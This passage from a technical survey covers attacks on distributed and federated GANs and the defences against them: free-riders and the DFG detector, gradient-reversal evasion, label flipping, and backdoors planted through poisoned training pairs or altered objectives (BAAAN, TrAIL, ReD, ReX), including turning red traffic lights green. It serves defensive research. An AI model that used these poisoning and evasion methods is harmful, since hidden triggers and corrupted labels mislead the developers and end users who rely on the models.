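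3. It runs the second batch through the discriminator, computes how the loss would change with each pixel, and returns these gradients.
4. The server combines all the gradients and updates the generator.

For a generator weight $w$, with $N$ participants and $b$ images per batch, the combined gradient is

$$\Delta w=\frac{1}{Nb}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{b} e_{n,i}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{n,i}}{\partial w}$$

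where $x_{n,i}$ is the $i$-th image sent to participant $n$ and $e_{n,i}$ is the gradient that the participant returns for it. The server computes the second factor itself. In the basic design it never sees the real data or the discriminators, so it has to take $e_{n,i}$ on trust.

In Jin and Li's experiments, each of the four hospitals trained its own generator, and the server averaged the results. *MD-GAN* reports that keeping the generator on the server instead roughly halves the participants' computation, compared with a similar design that averages both networks. But this also leaves free-riders with no harmless way to look like contributors. In FedAvg, a free-rider can send back the model it has just received, which slows training but doesn't misdirect it. An MD-GAN participant never receives the generator during training. The server would immediately notice a gradient of zero, so a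 free-rider has to return gradients that change the generator.

In one variant of MD-GAN, participants also swap discriminators at regular intervals. A discriminator that stays with one participant can overfit to that participant's images, and swapping exposes it to more of the data.

### Damage as a side effect

A 2022 preprint, *Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN*, measured the damage with five honest participants, who had 5,000 images each, and up to five free-riders. The free-riders gave their discriminators random weights and never trained them. They did not collude, since every additional free-rider would make the generator they wanted worse. All participants used WGAN-GP critics, and the FIDs on MNIST are averages of three runs:

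| Free-riders | FID without swapping | FID with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.98 | 74.05 |
| 1 | 80.76 | 81.60 |
| 2 | 83.39 | 85.96 |
| 3 | 87.34 | 89.02 |
| 4 | 92.96 | 95.76 |
| 5 | 99.67 | 104.43 |

Five free-riders raised FID by 29% without swapping and by 41% with it. Missing data can't explain this, because the five honest participants and their images were present in every run. *MD-GAN* had already tested the effect of participants crashing, which also removes their data. On MNIST, losing participants one by one made no significant difference, and on CIFAR-10 the scores stayed comparable to an ordinary GAN's until eight had crashed. Participants who return useless gradients may therefore do more harm than those who leave.

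An untrained discriminator's gradients don't average out, probably because its weights are set randomly once and then stay fixed. It gives high scores to the same meaningless patterns in every round, which keeps pushing the generator towards them. An honest participant's discriminator would learn to reject such patterns as they appeared.

Swapping improved FID slightly when everyone was honest, but made it worse with even one free-rider. The preprint attributes this to honest participants losing all the training they have put into their discriminators when they swap with free-riders. With five of each and random pairs, an honest participant's partner is a free-rider with probability 5/9, so nearly three of the five would lose their trained discriminators in the first swap. The free-riders get those discriminators and return better gradients for a while. But only the five honest participants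 do any training, which has to maintain all ten discriminators, and the free-riders' feedback becomes outdated as the generator changes.

Each run had only 200 generator updates, two in each of 100 rounds, compared with 50,000 in most of *MD-GAN*'s experiments. It is unclear whether longer training would reduce the damage or let it accumulate.

### Finding free-riders with an untrained reference

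The preprint's defence, DFG, relies on the server being able to make an untrained discriminator of its own. Every ten rounds, it does the following:

1. The server sends the same 500 generated images, the probe set, to every participant.
2. Each participant returns its discriminator's 500 scores.
3. The server scores the images with a reference discriminator that it has deliberately left untrained.
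4. It divides all the score vectors, including the reference's, into two clusters by distance. It treats every participant in the reference's cluster as a free-rider and ignores their gradients.

An extended version, DFG+, protects swaps between participants. The server tells each participant how far its scores are from each of the others'. The participant divides these distances into two clusters, assumes the participants in the nearer cluster are honest, and refuses to swap with the rest.

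The reference discriminator is essential because two-way clustering always produces two clusters. If nobody is free-riding, the reference can occupy one of them alone. In the preprint's test without the reference, the server excluded honest participants even though there were no free-riders.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, DFG and DFG+ identified every free-rider and never excluded an honest participant. The generators recovered only partly:

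| Dataset | Swapping | FID, no free-riders | FID, five free-riders | FID, five free-riders with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 78.59 | 95.67 | 85.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 78.36 | 101.98 | 86.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 80.45 | 96.07 | 88.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 79.40 | 101.37 | 90.31 |

The defence removed between half and two thirds of the damage. The preprint attributes the rest to the first ten rounds, before the first check. Averaged over one to five free-riders, the defence lowered FID by 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 5.2% on CIFAR-100 without swapping, and by 13.2% and 11.5% with it. (The preprint's text assigns these averages to the wrong datasets, as its own table of results shows.)

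The free-riders drew their random weights by the same method as the reference, which made perfect detection easier. The preprint acknowledges this, but says that free-riders who used another method should still be distinguishable from honest participants.

### Better-disguised free-riders

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Free-Riders Attacks in Distributed Generative Adversarial Networks*, the published version of the study, tested that expectation. They gave free-riders three strategies:

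- Lazy free-riders still don't train, but choose at random among four ways of setting their initial weights. Honest participants all use the same one.
- Others train on synthetic data. They treat the server's generated images as real and random noise as fake.
- The third kind use a discriminator that somebody else has already trained. In the experiments, it came from a GAN trained on all of CIFAR-100.

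Zhao and colleagues also changed the defence by adding a second reference discriminator, which the server trains on real images, and tried an isolation forest as an alternative to clustering. The server accepts whichever group contains the trained reference. The table gives FIDs for five honest participants and five free-riders, without swapping. With no free-riders, FID was about 105 on CIFAR-100 and 79 on CIFAR-10.

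| Dataset | Strategy | No defence | Clustering | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Lazy | 396.5 | 163.4 | 128.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Synthetic data | 396.1 | 163.6 | 132.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 362.8 | 142.0 | 172.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lazy | 454.1 | 137.9 | 128.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic data | 449.8 | 131.7 | 129.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained | 174.3 | 116.5 | 139.6 |

An untrained generator gets an FID near 400 on CIFAR-100, so five undetected free-riders of any kind practically prevented learning there. Yet in the preprint, five free-riders raised FID only to 96. The published paper doesn't explain the difference. The new initial weights may be one cause, since larger weights can produce larger gradients and the server doesn't limit their size. But free-riders who trained on synthetic data did just as much damage, and the CIFAR-100 FID without free-riders also differs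 between the two papers (80 and 105), so something else probably changed too.

Training a discriminator on synthetic data fails because it learns only to tell the generator's output from noise, while the generator needs feedback on how its output differs from real images. A pretrained discriminator is more useful. On CIFAR-100 without any defence, FID stayed below 130 with up to four pretrained discriminators but jumped to 363 with five, even though they had been trained on ten times as many images as any honest participant's discriminator. They were frozen, so the generator could probably learn to exploit their mistakes.

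Detection was no longer perfect with five lazy free-riders and clustering. DFG caught 65% of them on CIFAR-100 and 53% on CIFAR-10, and about 95% of the participants it excluded were free-riders. Lazy free-riders with different kinds of initial weights don't resemble each other, so splitting participants into two clusters doesn't always group them all together. On CIFAR-10, DFG missed more than two of the five on average. FID was still only 138, whereas two free-riders had raised it to 391 without a defence, so DFG may have caught the most harmful ones.

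Swapping makes detection harder because a free-rider can receive a trained discriminator and use it to pass the next check. With ten free-riders and five honest participants on CIFAR-10, the isolation forest lowered FID from 471 to 140 without swapping, but only from 478 to 428 with swapping.

The second reference requires the server to hold real images. In these experiments, the server had 5,000, as many as each honest participant. MD-GAN is meant for cases where the data can't leave their owners, and many servers would have no such set.

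### A participant who means harm

DFG is designed to detect participants who haven't trained on the right data, but its published accuracy figures, in both versions, are for untrained discriminators. A malicious participant can instead train its discriminator on the wrong data. For example, nine participants might want a generator of handwritten digits while a tenth trains its discriminator on pictures of clothing. Generated digits look nothing like clothing, so this discriminator confidently scores them as fake, much as an honest discriminator does while the digits are still poor.

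For example, suppose honest discriminators score the probe images at about 0.2, the malicious one at 0.1 and the untrained reference at 0.5. Over 500 images, the Euclidean distance from the malicious scores is $0.1\sqrt{500}\approx 2.2$ to the honest ones and $0.4\sqrt{500}\approx 8.9$ to the reference. DFG would put the malicious participant in the honest cluster, and DFG+ would let it swap discriminators with an honest participant.

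Successful training would make the problem worse. As the generated digits come to resemble the real data, an honest discriminator's scores approach one half, which is also roughly what an untrained network with small random weights outputs. The server could then put the honest participants in the reference's cluster and keep only the malicious one. Real GANs seldom get that close to equilibrium, and the critics in these experiments output unbounded scores, so the exact numbers would differ. But whether a participant's feedback resembles an untrained network's is still poor evidence of the participant's intent.

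Pretrained free-riders are the closest published case. On CIFAR-10, their discriminators were pretrained on a different dataset, and DFG still lowered FID from 174 to 117. But DFG used a reference trained on real images, and the pretrained discriminators were frozen. A malicious participant who kept training against the current generator would probably be harder to distinguish from honest ones.

How much could the clothing discriminator achieve? The calculation for Jin and Li's patched images also applies to MD-GAN. With one malicious participant in ten, the best share $a$ of clothing in the generator's output satisfies

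$$\left(\frac{2-a}{1-a}\right)^9=\frac{1+a}{a}$$

which gives $a\approx 0.002$. The nine honest discriminators suppress the clothing almost completely. With three malicious participants in ten, the share rises to about 18%. These are ideal figures, and the patched images did far more damage than theirs predicted.

An attacker who has some real data can do better by handling the probes and the training separately, because DFG examines scores while the generator learns from gradients. The attacker can train a discriminator properly, use it to answer every probe truthfully, and return its gradients with the sign reversed. This resembles the flips that Xu and colleagues studied, except that one participant flips everything. If the other nine participants return similar gradients, multiplying the reversed gradients by nine cancels theirs, and any larger factor reverses the average. Because *MD-GAN*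 also uses Adam, even a small reversed average could produce steps of nearly full length in the wrong direction.

### Robust averaging for adversarial training

*MD-GAN* warned in 2018 that participants might make their discriminators give the generator false feedback, and Zhao and colleagues deferred the study of adversaries who want to degrade the generator. No published study seems to have tested such an adversary in an MD-GAN. The closest research concerns Byzantine participants, who may send the server anything.

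As a simple protection, the server could compute $\Delta w$ separately for each participant and take the median of each component instead of the mean. If nine participants return values near 1 and an attacker returns −19, the mean is about −1 but the median is still close to 1. This takes more computation because the server can no longer combine the feedback before passing it back through the generator. *MULTI-FLGANs* (2022), which describes a design with several shared generators and discriminators, suggests using medians and similar rules to defend against poisoned models but does not test them.

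*Distributed Statistical Min-Max Learning in the Presence of Byzantine Agents* (Adibi, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal guarantees for problems in which one side minimises an objective, the other maximises it, and some participants are malicious. The results require the objective to be convex for the minimising side and concave for the maximising side, which is generally not true of neural networks. They also require fewer than one participant in 16 to be malicious, so they don't cover a group of ten with even one malicious member.

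Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, raised that limit to just under half. They allow any rule for combining updates whose result $\hat y$ stays close to the honest average $\bar y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat y-\bar y\rVert^2\le c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest share of participants who may be malicious, $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and $c$ is a constant. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, except by improving the constant. An attacker can cause a larger error when honest updates differ more, and they will differ when participants have different kinds of images. The convergence proofs also need assumptions about the objective that a GAN may not satisfy.

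In Tupitsa and colleagues' other method, the server randomly picks some participants each round to recompute what others sent in the previous round, using the same random seeds. If two answers differ, it removes both participants, since at least one must be malicious. The researchers compared this method with an approximate geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) on a CIFAR-10 GAN with ten participants, two of them malicious. Checking gave better FIDs, most clearly against an attack called "a little is enough", which hides false updates within the normal variation among honest ones. They ran each setting only once because of the cost.

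In that experiment, participants sent updates for both networks, whereas participants in MD-GAN send gradients on images. Checking another participant's gradients by recomputing them would also be hard in MD-GAN, because the checker needs the same real images and participants keep theirs private.

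## Flipped labels in a shared class-conditional generator

A participant can corrupt a shared conditional generator using only genuine images, by changing their class labels. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh studied clients who relabel images of one class, the source, as another class, the target. If the source is cats and the target is dogs, the generator later produces some cats when asked for dogs. The relabeled images carry no added mark like Jin and Li's patch.

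The malicious clients change each source label to the target label with probability $q$ (the paper writes $p$). In a stronger variant, they also multiply the weight of these images in the local loss by a factor $r$, as if each image appeared $r$ times. They control their own data and training but return parameters in the usual form. The server combines these parameters with FedAvg and uses no defence.

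### How a discriminator judges an image with its label

The discriminator of a conditional GAN scores pairs of images and labels. A real pair is a training image with its label, and a fake pair is a generated image with the label given to the generator. Even a flawless picture of a cat should get a low score when paired with the label "dog", because clean data contain no such pair.

Write $p(x,y)$ for the distribution of real pairs and $g(x,y)$ for that of fake ones. The optimal discriminator is again $p/(p+g)$, and its raw score before squashing is $\log(p/g)$, which splits into two parts:

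$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{g(x,y)}=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}$$

The first part measures how well the label suits the image, and the second how realistic the image is whatever its label. Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, designed a network with the same two parts. It turns the image into a list of features $\phi(x)$, learns a vector $v_y$ for each class, and computes

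$$s(x,y)=v_y\cdot\phi(x)+\psi(\phi(x))$$

The inner product is large when the image's features point in the same direction as the class vector, while $\psi$ ignores the label. Most earlier designs appended the label to the image or its features. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Miyato and Koyama computed FID within each class and got 103 with the projection discriminator and 141 when they appended the label to the features.

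Shah and Ghosh used a projection discriminator. When a cat is labelled "dog", training treats the image and label as a real pair, so the update raises the pair's score by adding a multiple of the cat's features to the class vector $v_{\text{dog}}$. After enough of these updates, cats score well under the label "dog", and the gradient pushes the generator towards drawing cats when it is given that label. Other conditional discriminators have the same weakness, since the optimal score depends only on the image-label pairs in the data.

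### How much of the target class changes

Suppose first that all the clients' images were in one pool. Let $P_t$ and $P_s$ be the true distributions of target and source images, $\Pi_t$ and $\Pi_s$ their shares of the data, and $\alpha$ the share of malicious clients. Images labelled as the target then follow the mixture

$$\tilde P_t=(1-\lambda)P_t+\lambda P_s,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha qr\,\Pi_s}{\Pi_t+\alpha qr\,\Pi_s}$$

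This is Shah and Ghosh's formula, with $\lambda$ in place of their $\beta$. For example, if ten clients each have 100 cats and 100 dogs, and two of them relabel half their cats as dogs, the pool contains 1,000 real dogs and 100 cats labelled "dog", so $\lambda=100/1100=1/11$, or 9%. With $r=3$, those cats count as 300, and $\lambda=300/1300=3/13$, or 23%.

FedAvg only approximates training on pooled data. If every client took a single plain gradient step per round, averaging the results would equal one step on their combined loss. In practice, each client makes several passes over its own data before the server averages, so its network moves towards parameters that fit that data. The server also weights clients by their number of images, which $r$ does not change.

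A second calculation, which is not in the paper, illustrates the difference. With $r=3$, a malicious client in the example has 100 dogs and the equivalent of 150 cats under the label "dog", so 60% of its "dogs" are cats. If averaging the networks had the same effect as averaging their learned distributions, the shared generator would produce cats in $0.2\times 60\%=12\%$ of requests for a dog, about half the pooled figure. That share could not exceed 20%, however large $r$ became. Averaging parameters does not necessarily average distributions, so neither figure is a firm prediction.

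The paper's algorithm also differs slightly from the formula. It applies the weight $r$ to every source image at a malicious client, flipped or not, then divides the loss by the total weight. With ten equally common classes, this reduces the pooled share in the example from 23% to 21%.

### Experiments with 50 clients

Shah and Ghosh divided three datasets among 50 clients. The malicious clients relabelled 3s as 2s in FEMNIST (handwritten characters divided by writer), 3s as 8s in MNIST, and cats as dogs in CIFAR-10. They flipped every source label ($q=1$), with $r=1$ or $r=5$. Shah and Ghosh varied the number of malicious clients from 0 to 50 in steps of five.

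To measure the damage, Shah and Ghosh estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source images and the images generated for the target label, using features that describe the directions of edges. A lower value means that the "dogs" look more like cats. The divergence from the true target class measures how far the "dogs" have moved away from dogs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for $r=5$:

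| Malicious clients | $\lambda$ by the formula | Divergence from cats | Divergence from dogs | Overall FID | FID for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 305 | 0.5 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 282 | 47 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 269 | 55 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 258 | 60 | 54.1 | 113.5 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 219 | 59 | 54.6 | 124.8 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 183 | 75 | 55.2 | 134.6 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 169 | 110 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

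In the last row every client is malicious, so the figure of 0.83 does not describe an attack by a minority.

Shah and Ghosh's theory predicts that, for small $\lambda$, the first divergence falls in proportion to $\lambda$ while the second grows only with $\lambda^2$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\Vert\tilde P_t)\approx\mathrm{KL}(P_s\Vert P_t)-\lambda\,\chi^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\tilde P_t)\approx\tfrac12\lambda^2\chi^2$$

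Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared distance between the two classes. They conclude that the damage grows faster than the evidence of it and that the experiments confirm this.

The numbers fit that claim poorly. The divergence from cats falls by 37 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and by 100 as it goes from 0.5 to 0.83. This divergence is closer to linear in the number of malicious clients, as it would be if FedAvg averaged the clients' distributions. The divergence from dogs jumps with the first five malicious clients and then hardly changes until there are more than 30.

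The formula also implies that five clients with $r=5$ should do as much damage as 25 clients with $r=1$, since $\lambda$ is one third in both cases. But the divergence from cats was 282 with five clients and 219 with 25, so recruiting more clients seems to help an attacker more than raising the weights. Without the extra weight, five or ten malicious clients did not bring the "dogs" measurably closer to cats.

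A more basic problem is that the measured divergences, 282 from cats and 47 from dogs, are too large. If a third of the generator's "dogs" really followed the distribution of cats, $\tilde P_t$ would be at least $P_s/3$ everywhere, so the divergence from cats could be at most $\log 3\approx1.1$. By the same argument, the divergence from dogs could be at most $\log 1.5\approx0.4$. The estimator multiplies the average difference in log distance by the number of features, so small differences between two training runs may produce large values. Comparing two clean generators trained from different random starting points would have shown how much of the 47 comes from the attack.

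The approximations are also unsuitable for classes this distinct. They hold only while $\lambda\chi^2$ is small, and $\chi^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, which is enormous for a divergence near 305. The generated samples and the class-level FIDs are better evidence that the attack works. In the samples, the target class visibly drifts towards the source.

### What the server could notice

The attack raises overall FID only slightly, because FID is computed without labels and a cat generated in place of a dog is still a realistic image from the dataset. On CIFAR-10, FID rose by 0.6% with five malicious clients and by 6.5% with all 50 malicious, slightly more than the 6% limit that Shah and Ghosh state in their text. On MNIST, it rose by 10% with all 50 malicious.

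FID for the target class alone is far more sensitive. Five malicious clients raised it by 44% on CIFAR-10, 49% on FEMNIST and 81% on MNIST. A defender could measure FID for each class without guessing the source, which takes only ten comparisons for CIFAR-10. Shah and Ghosh argue instead that a defender would not know which source and target to watch and would have to check every ordered pair of classes, or 90 pairs for CIFAR-10. The main obstacle to the per-class check is that the server needs trusted images of each class, which it may not have. Honest clients could run the check on their own images instead.

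Shah and Ghosh describe the malicious updates as indistinguishable from honest ones, but they did not measure the updates or test any defence. FedDetect, which looks for unusual generator losses, would probably have difficulty detecting this attack. In the cat and dog example, with ten equally common classes and $r=1$, a malicious client's best discriminator scores a realistic dog at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Dogs make up 15% of that client's requests, so the average loss rises only from −0.69 to −0.67. A discriminator that rejects every fake, as in Jin and Li's attack, raises the average loss almost to zero.

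If clients also send their discriminators to the server, it may be better to look for the attack in the class vectors. Flipped labels pull $v_{\text{dog}}$ towards cats at the malicious clients and leave most other class vectors unchanged, so the server could compare clients one vector at a time. As with FedDetect, honest clients with unusual data could also stand out.

### Classifiers trained on the mislabelled output

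Nobody seems to have measured the effect of this federated attack on a downstream classifier. The closest measurement comes from centralised training. In *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018) imitated common confusions in CIFAR-10 by relabelling trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and by swapping the labels of cats and dogs. They trained a conditional GAN with a projection discriminator on these labels, trained a classifier on the GAN's images, and tested it on real ones, averaging the results over two GANs.

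| Labels flipped in the affected classes | FID of the generator | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2 | 80.4% |
| 30% | 10.9 | 73.5% |
| 50% | 11.4 | 65.9% |
| 70% | 10.7 | 59.8% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 51.0% |

The classifier lost 29 points of accuracy while FID stayed almost constant. The attack affected five of the ten classes, so an attack on a single pair would reduce overall accuracy much less and concentrate the errors in the source class.

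In the cat and dog example, suppose a developer generates equal numbers of each class with $\lambda=3/13$. For every 13 cats labelled "cat", 3 are labelled "dog". An ideal classifier that returns the most likely label would still recognise every cat, but would give each one a $3/16$ (19%) chance of being a dog. Real networks tolerate flipped labels less well. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by seven points between 10% and 30% flips, although most labels were still correct.

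The effect also depends on how many images of each class the developer requests. If the developer requests five times as many dogs as cats, 15 cats labelled "dog" outnumber the 13 labelled correctly, so even the ideal classifier calls a cat a dog. This could be serious in medicine. If an attacker relabels malignant lesions as benign, a developer would strengthen the attack by generating many more benign images than malignant ones to match what clinics see.

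Generators seem to reproduce wrong labels more closely than classifiers do. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, found that a standard conditional GAN trained on MNIST with half the labels wrong generated the requested digit 48% of the time. *Latent Space Conditioning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) also reports that accuracy falls almost linearly as the share of wrong labels increases.

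The problem also affects models trained without a discriminator. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with random label errors. The share of generated images that matched the requested class fell from 94% to 84% with 9% of labels wrong, and to 41% with half of them wrong, while FID stayed roughly stable. A classifier trained on real images with the same error rates reached 95% and 85% accuracy, compared with its usual 95.3%. A generator that fits its data well has to reproduce random label errors that a classifier can average out.

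### Adding the same errors to the generated labels

Thekumparampil and colleagues proposed a remedy that leaves the wrong labels in the data. Their GAN, RCGAN, corrupts the labels of generated images in the same way before the discriminator sees them. The pattern of errors is a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ carries the label $j$. In the example with $r=1$, 10% of all cats carry the label "dog" and every dog has the right label, so

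$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with cats in the first row. The training program requests equal numbers of cats and dogs from the generator, and then relabels 10% of the cats. If the generator obeys every request, 1 in 11 of the fakes labelled "dog" is a cat, exactly as in the real data. If it also drew cats on request for a dog, the discriminator would see too many cats under that label and score them down. The generator therefore does best with clean classes.

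This works only if no two clean distributions look the same after corruption, which requires $C$ to have an inverse. Thekumparampil and colleagues proved that

$$d(P,Q)\le\lVert C^{-1}\rVert_\infty\,d(\tilde P,\tilde Q)$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, $P$ and $Q$ are the real and generated distributions of correctly labelled pairs, and the tildes mark their corrupted versions. The factor is the largest sum of absolute values along any row of $C^{-1}$. It is about 1.2 in the example, so a generator that matches the corrupted data closely must be nearly as close to the clean data. If half of all cats were mislabelled, the factor would be 3. If all of them were, as in the last row of Shah and Ghosh's experiment, $C$ would have no inverse and nothing in the labels would separate cats from dogs.

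Thekumparampil and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail in practice, where the discriminator is a limited network, if that network is badly chosen. It holds for a suitably constrained projection discriminator, because flipping labels only replaces the class vectors $v_y$ with mixtures of them, which the network can still represent. On MNIST with half the labels wrong, RCGAN generated the requested digit 99% of the time, compared with 86% for an earlier method that corrupts generated data without a projection discriminator.

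The table shows how often generated images belonged to the requested class. RCGAN is given $C$, while a second version, RCGAN-U, learns it during training.

| Wrong labels | MNIST, standard | MNIST, RCGAN | MNIST, RCGAN-U | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, RCGAN | CIFAR-10, RCGAN-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 99% | 100% | 51% | 72% | 82% |
| 40% | 57% | 99% | 99% | 34% | 70% | 71% |
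| 60% | 38% | 98% | 99% | 15% | 44% | 26% |
| 80% | 19% | 44% | 49% | 12% | 11% | 13% |

Without label errors, the CIFAR-10 generator reached only 75%, so the 82% for RCGAN-U is probably due partly to chance. All these tests spread label errors evenly over the other classes rather than flipping labels from one chosen class to another.

Learning $C$ from the data requires extra assumptions. A set of "dogs" that is one-eleventh cats could result from flipped labels or from a "dog" class that really includes some cat-like animals. It is impossible to tell which from the data alone, just as it was impossible to identify the decoys in a poisoned training set. RCGAN-U therefore assumes that each class's most common label is the correct one, and adds a classifier trained on the noisy labels to keep the classes in order. On CIFAR-10, the learned matrix still had its classes permuted until Thekumparampil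 and colleagues initialized it close to the correct arrangement.

Kaneko and colleagues proposed the same correction and tested it on class-specific flips, using a matrix estimated from the noisy data. At 90% flips on CIFAR-10, it raised the downstream classifier's accuracy from 51% to 66%. The estimate could fail completely on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. With 70% of labels replaced at random, the classifier's accuracy fell from 8% to 1%, the level of random guessing. They also tested the correction on a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, estimating the matrix from 25,000 images that had both clean and noisy labels. Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. For diffusion models, *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) reports better results than an earlier robust method when labels are flipped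 at random.

None of these methods was designed for a federation in which only some clients flip labels. There, each client has its own confusion matrix, and the corruption step would run inside each client's training program, where a malicious client could skip it. If an honest client with correct labels applied the pool's matrix, it would create a mismatch by comparing clean real pairs with corrupted fake ones. Kaneko and colleagues found that an error of up to 20 percentage points in the assumed noise rate did relatively little harm, so a small correction might be tolerable. The server would still have to learn which classes the attacker had chosen, and the attacker could change them between rounds.

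## Hidden outputs planted through images the discriminator accepts

Flipped labels corrupt a class that the developer asks for by name, so checking that class can reveal the damage. An attacker can instead leave the ordinary output intact and add something that appears only under certain conditions. Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, did this by altering only the training images. One target was a model that removes raindrops from a car's camera images before other software detects traffic lights and signs. The poisoned model still removed the raindrops, but it also turned red lights green.

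### A second task in the training pairs

The rain-removal model DeRaindrop Net learns from pairs of photographs, one with raindrops and one without. Ding and colleagues pasted red traffic lights at random places in the rainy picture and green ones at the same places in the clean picture. With enough of these pairs, the model also learned to turn red lights green, which they call a "by-product" goal. Another by-product goal was to change 30 km/h speed limit signs to 80. They altered 6.25% of the pairs, adding five lights or three signs to each, which changed less than 0.2% of the pixels in the dataset.

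Another version used a trigger, so the light changed only if the picture also contained a cartoon pattern. Half of the altered pairs contained the pattern and showed the light changing from red to green. The other half had no pattern and kept the light red, which taught the model not to change the light when the pattern was absent.

The attacks barely affected rain removal. SSIM, a score for how closely two images match, fell by at most 0.35%, and PSNR, a measure based on pixel errors, fell by at most 1.6%. Ding and colleagues tested the hidden task on separate car-camera pictures of traffic lights and signs. By SSIM, the output was about 2.9 times as similar to the attacker's green light as the input was. For speed signs the factor was only 1.1, probably because a 30 sign already looks much like an 80 sign. They did not report how often a light changed completely or connect the model to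 a driving system, so the effect on driving is unknown.

DeRaindrop Net trains with a discriminator but also compares each output directly with its clean partner, and that comparison can teach the model to produce the by-product even without the discriminator. The attack also worked on RCAN, a model without a discriminator that sharpens low-resolution pictures, although it required poisoning 20% of the pairs. It worked on a translation model too, which learned to turn "Falling rock" into the German for a 100 km/h speed limit. The discriminator in DeRaindrop Net is therefore not the source of the weakness, but it doesn't protect against the attack either, because the clean partners it learns from include the pasted green lights. If it receives only the output image, it cannot detect that the light was originally red.

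### Why altered data cannot hide an output in the noise

Many GANs generate images from random noise, so there is no input image to carry a trigger. The attacker has to hide the unwanted output behind a particular noise vector. Poisoning the training data can't do this, because the noise is never an input to the discriminator. The value function depends only on how often each kind of image appears, not on which noise produced it. In the earlier example, planting copies of outcome C made the generator produce C 10% of the time, at noise vectors the attacker could not choose. Anyone who looked at a few dozen samples would probably notice C.

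In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn found that the unwanted images had to make up at least 10% of the training set before the generator reproduced them reasonably well. At that level, the images were no longer well hidden, and they destabilised training.

An attacker who controls the training program can get around this by changing the objective. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, presented what they believed was the first backdoor attack on GANs, and it used two discriminators. The usual one, $D$, compares the ordinary data with images made from ordinary noise. The extra one, $D_b$, compares the attacker's target images with images made from noise $z_b$ that contains the trigger. The generator then maximises

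$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_b(G(z_b))]$$

Salem and colleagues set the last value of the noise vector to −100 as the trigger. Noise values come from a standard normal distribution, so ordinary sampling would essentially never produce that value. Both discriminators give accurate feedback, and the attack consists entirely of adding the second one.

Given ordinary noise, the generators had FIDs of 4.4 on MNIST, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, all within about 2% of an unattacked GAN's. Given the trigger, they produced only part of their usual range of images, such as the digits 0 to 4 or only women's faces. In another test, a CIFAR-10 generator produced handwritten digits whenever the trigger was present, with an FID of 4.6.

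Rawat and colleagues replaced the second discriminator with a simple penalty. They chose a noise vector $z^*$ and a target image $x^*$, and trained the generator to minimise

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda\,\lVert G(z^*)-x^*\rVert^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the hidden output matters relative to the ordinary ones. In the first method, TrAIL, $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the usual GAN loss, so the discriminator helps train only the ordinary outputs. The other two methods, ReD and ReX, start from a trained generator and need neither a discriminator nor the training data. Their $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ measures how far the new generator's output is from the old one's on ordinary noise. ReD adjusts the existing weights, while ReX freezes them and trains neurons that it adds to the network.

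The target was a cartoon devil's face, and every method reproduced it closely. The table gives the results on MNIST. The last two columns show how close a defender came to finding the devil, measured by squared pixel difference.

| Generator | Discriminator's part | FID | Closest of 1 million random samples | Closest found by guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | Ordinary training | 7.7 | 1,820 | 821 |
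| BAAAN | A second one teaches the target | 9.7 | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| TrAIL | Trains ordinary images only | 7.9 | 882 | 0.10 |
| ReD | None | 7.0 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| ReX | None | 7.0 | 1,814 | 816 |

### Why a good FID does not rule out a backdoor

Two of the attacked generators in the table have better FIDs than the unattacked one. The FID calculation uses only images generated from ordinary noise, so it never includes the devil's face.

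A hidden output that occasionally leaks into ordinary samples would hardly change the FID either. In the earlier model of decoys ten standard deviations from real images, the FID is below 0.00003 when one sample in 10,000 is a decoy. At that rate, a developer who generated a million images to train a downstream model would still include about a hundred hidden outputs in the training set.

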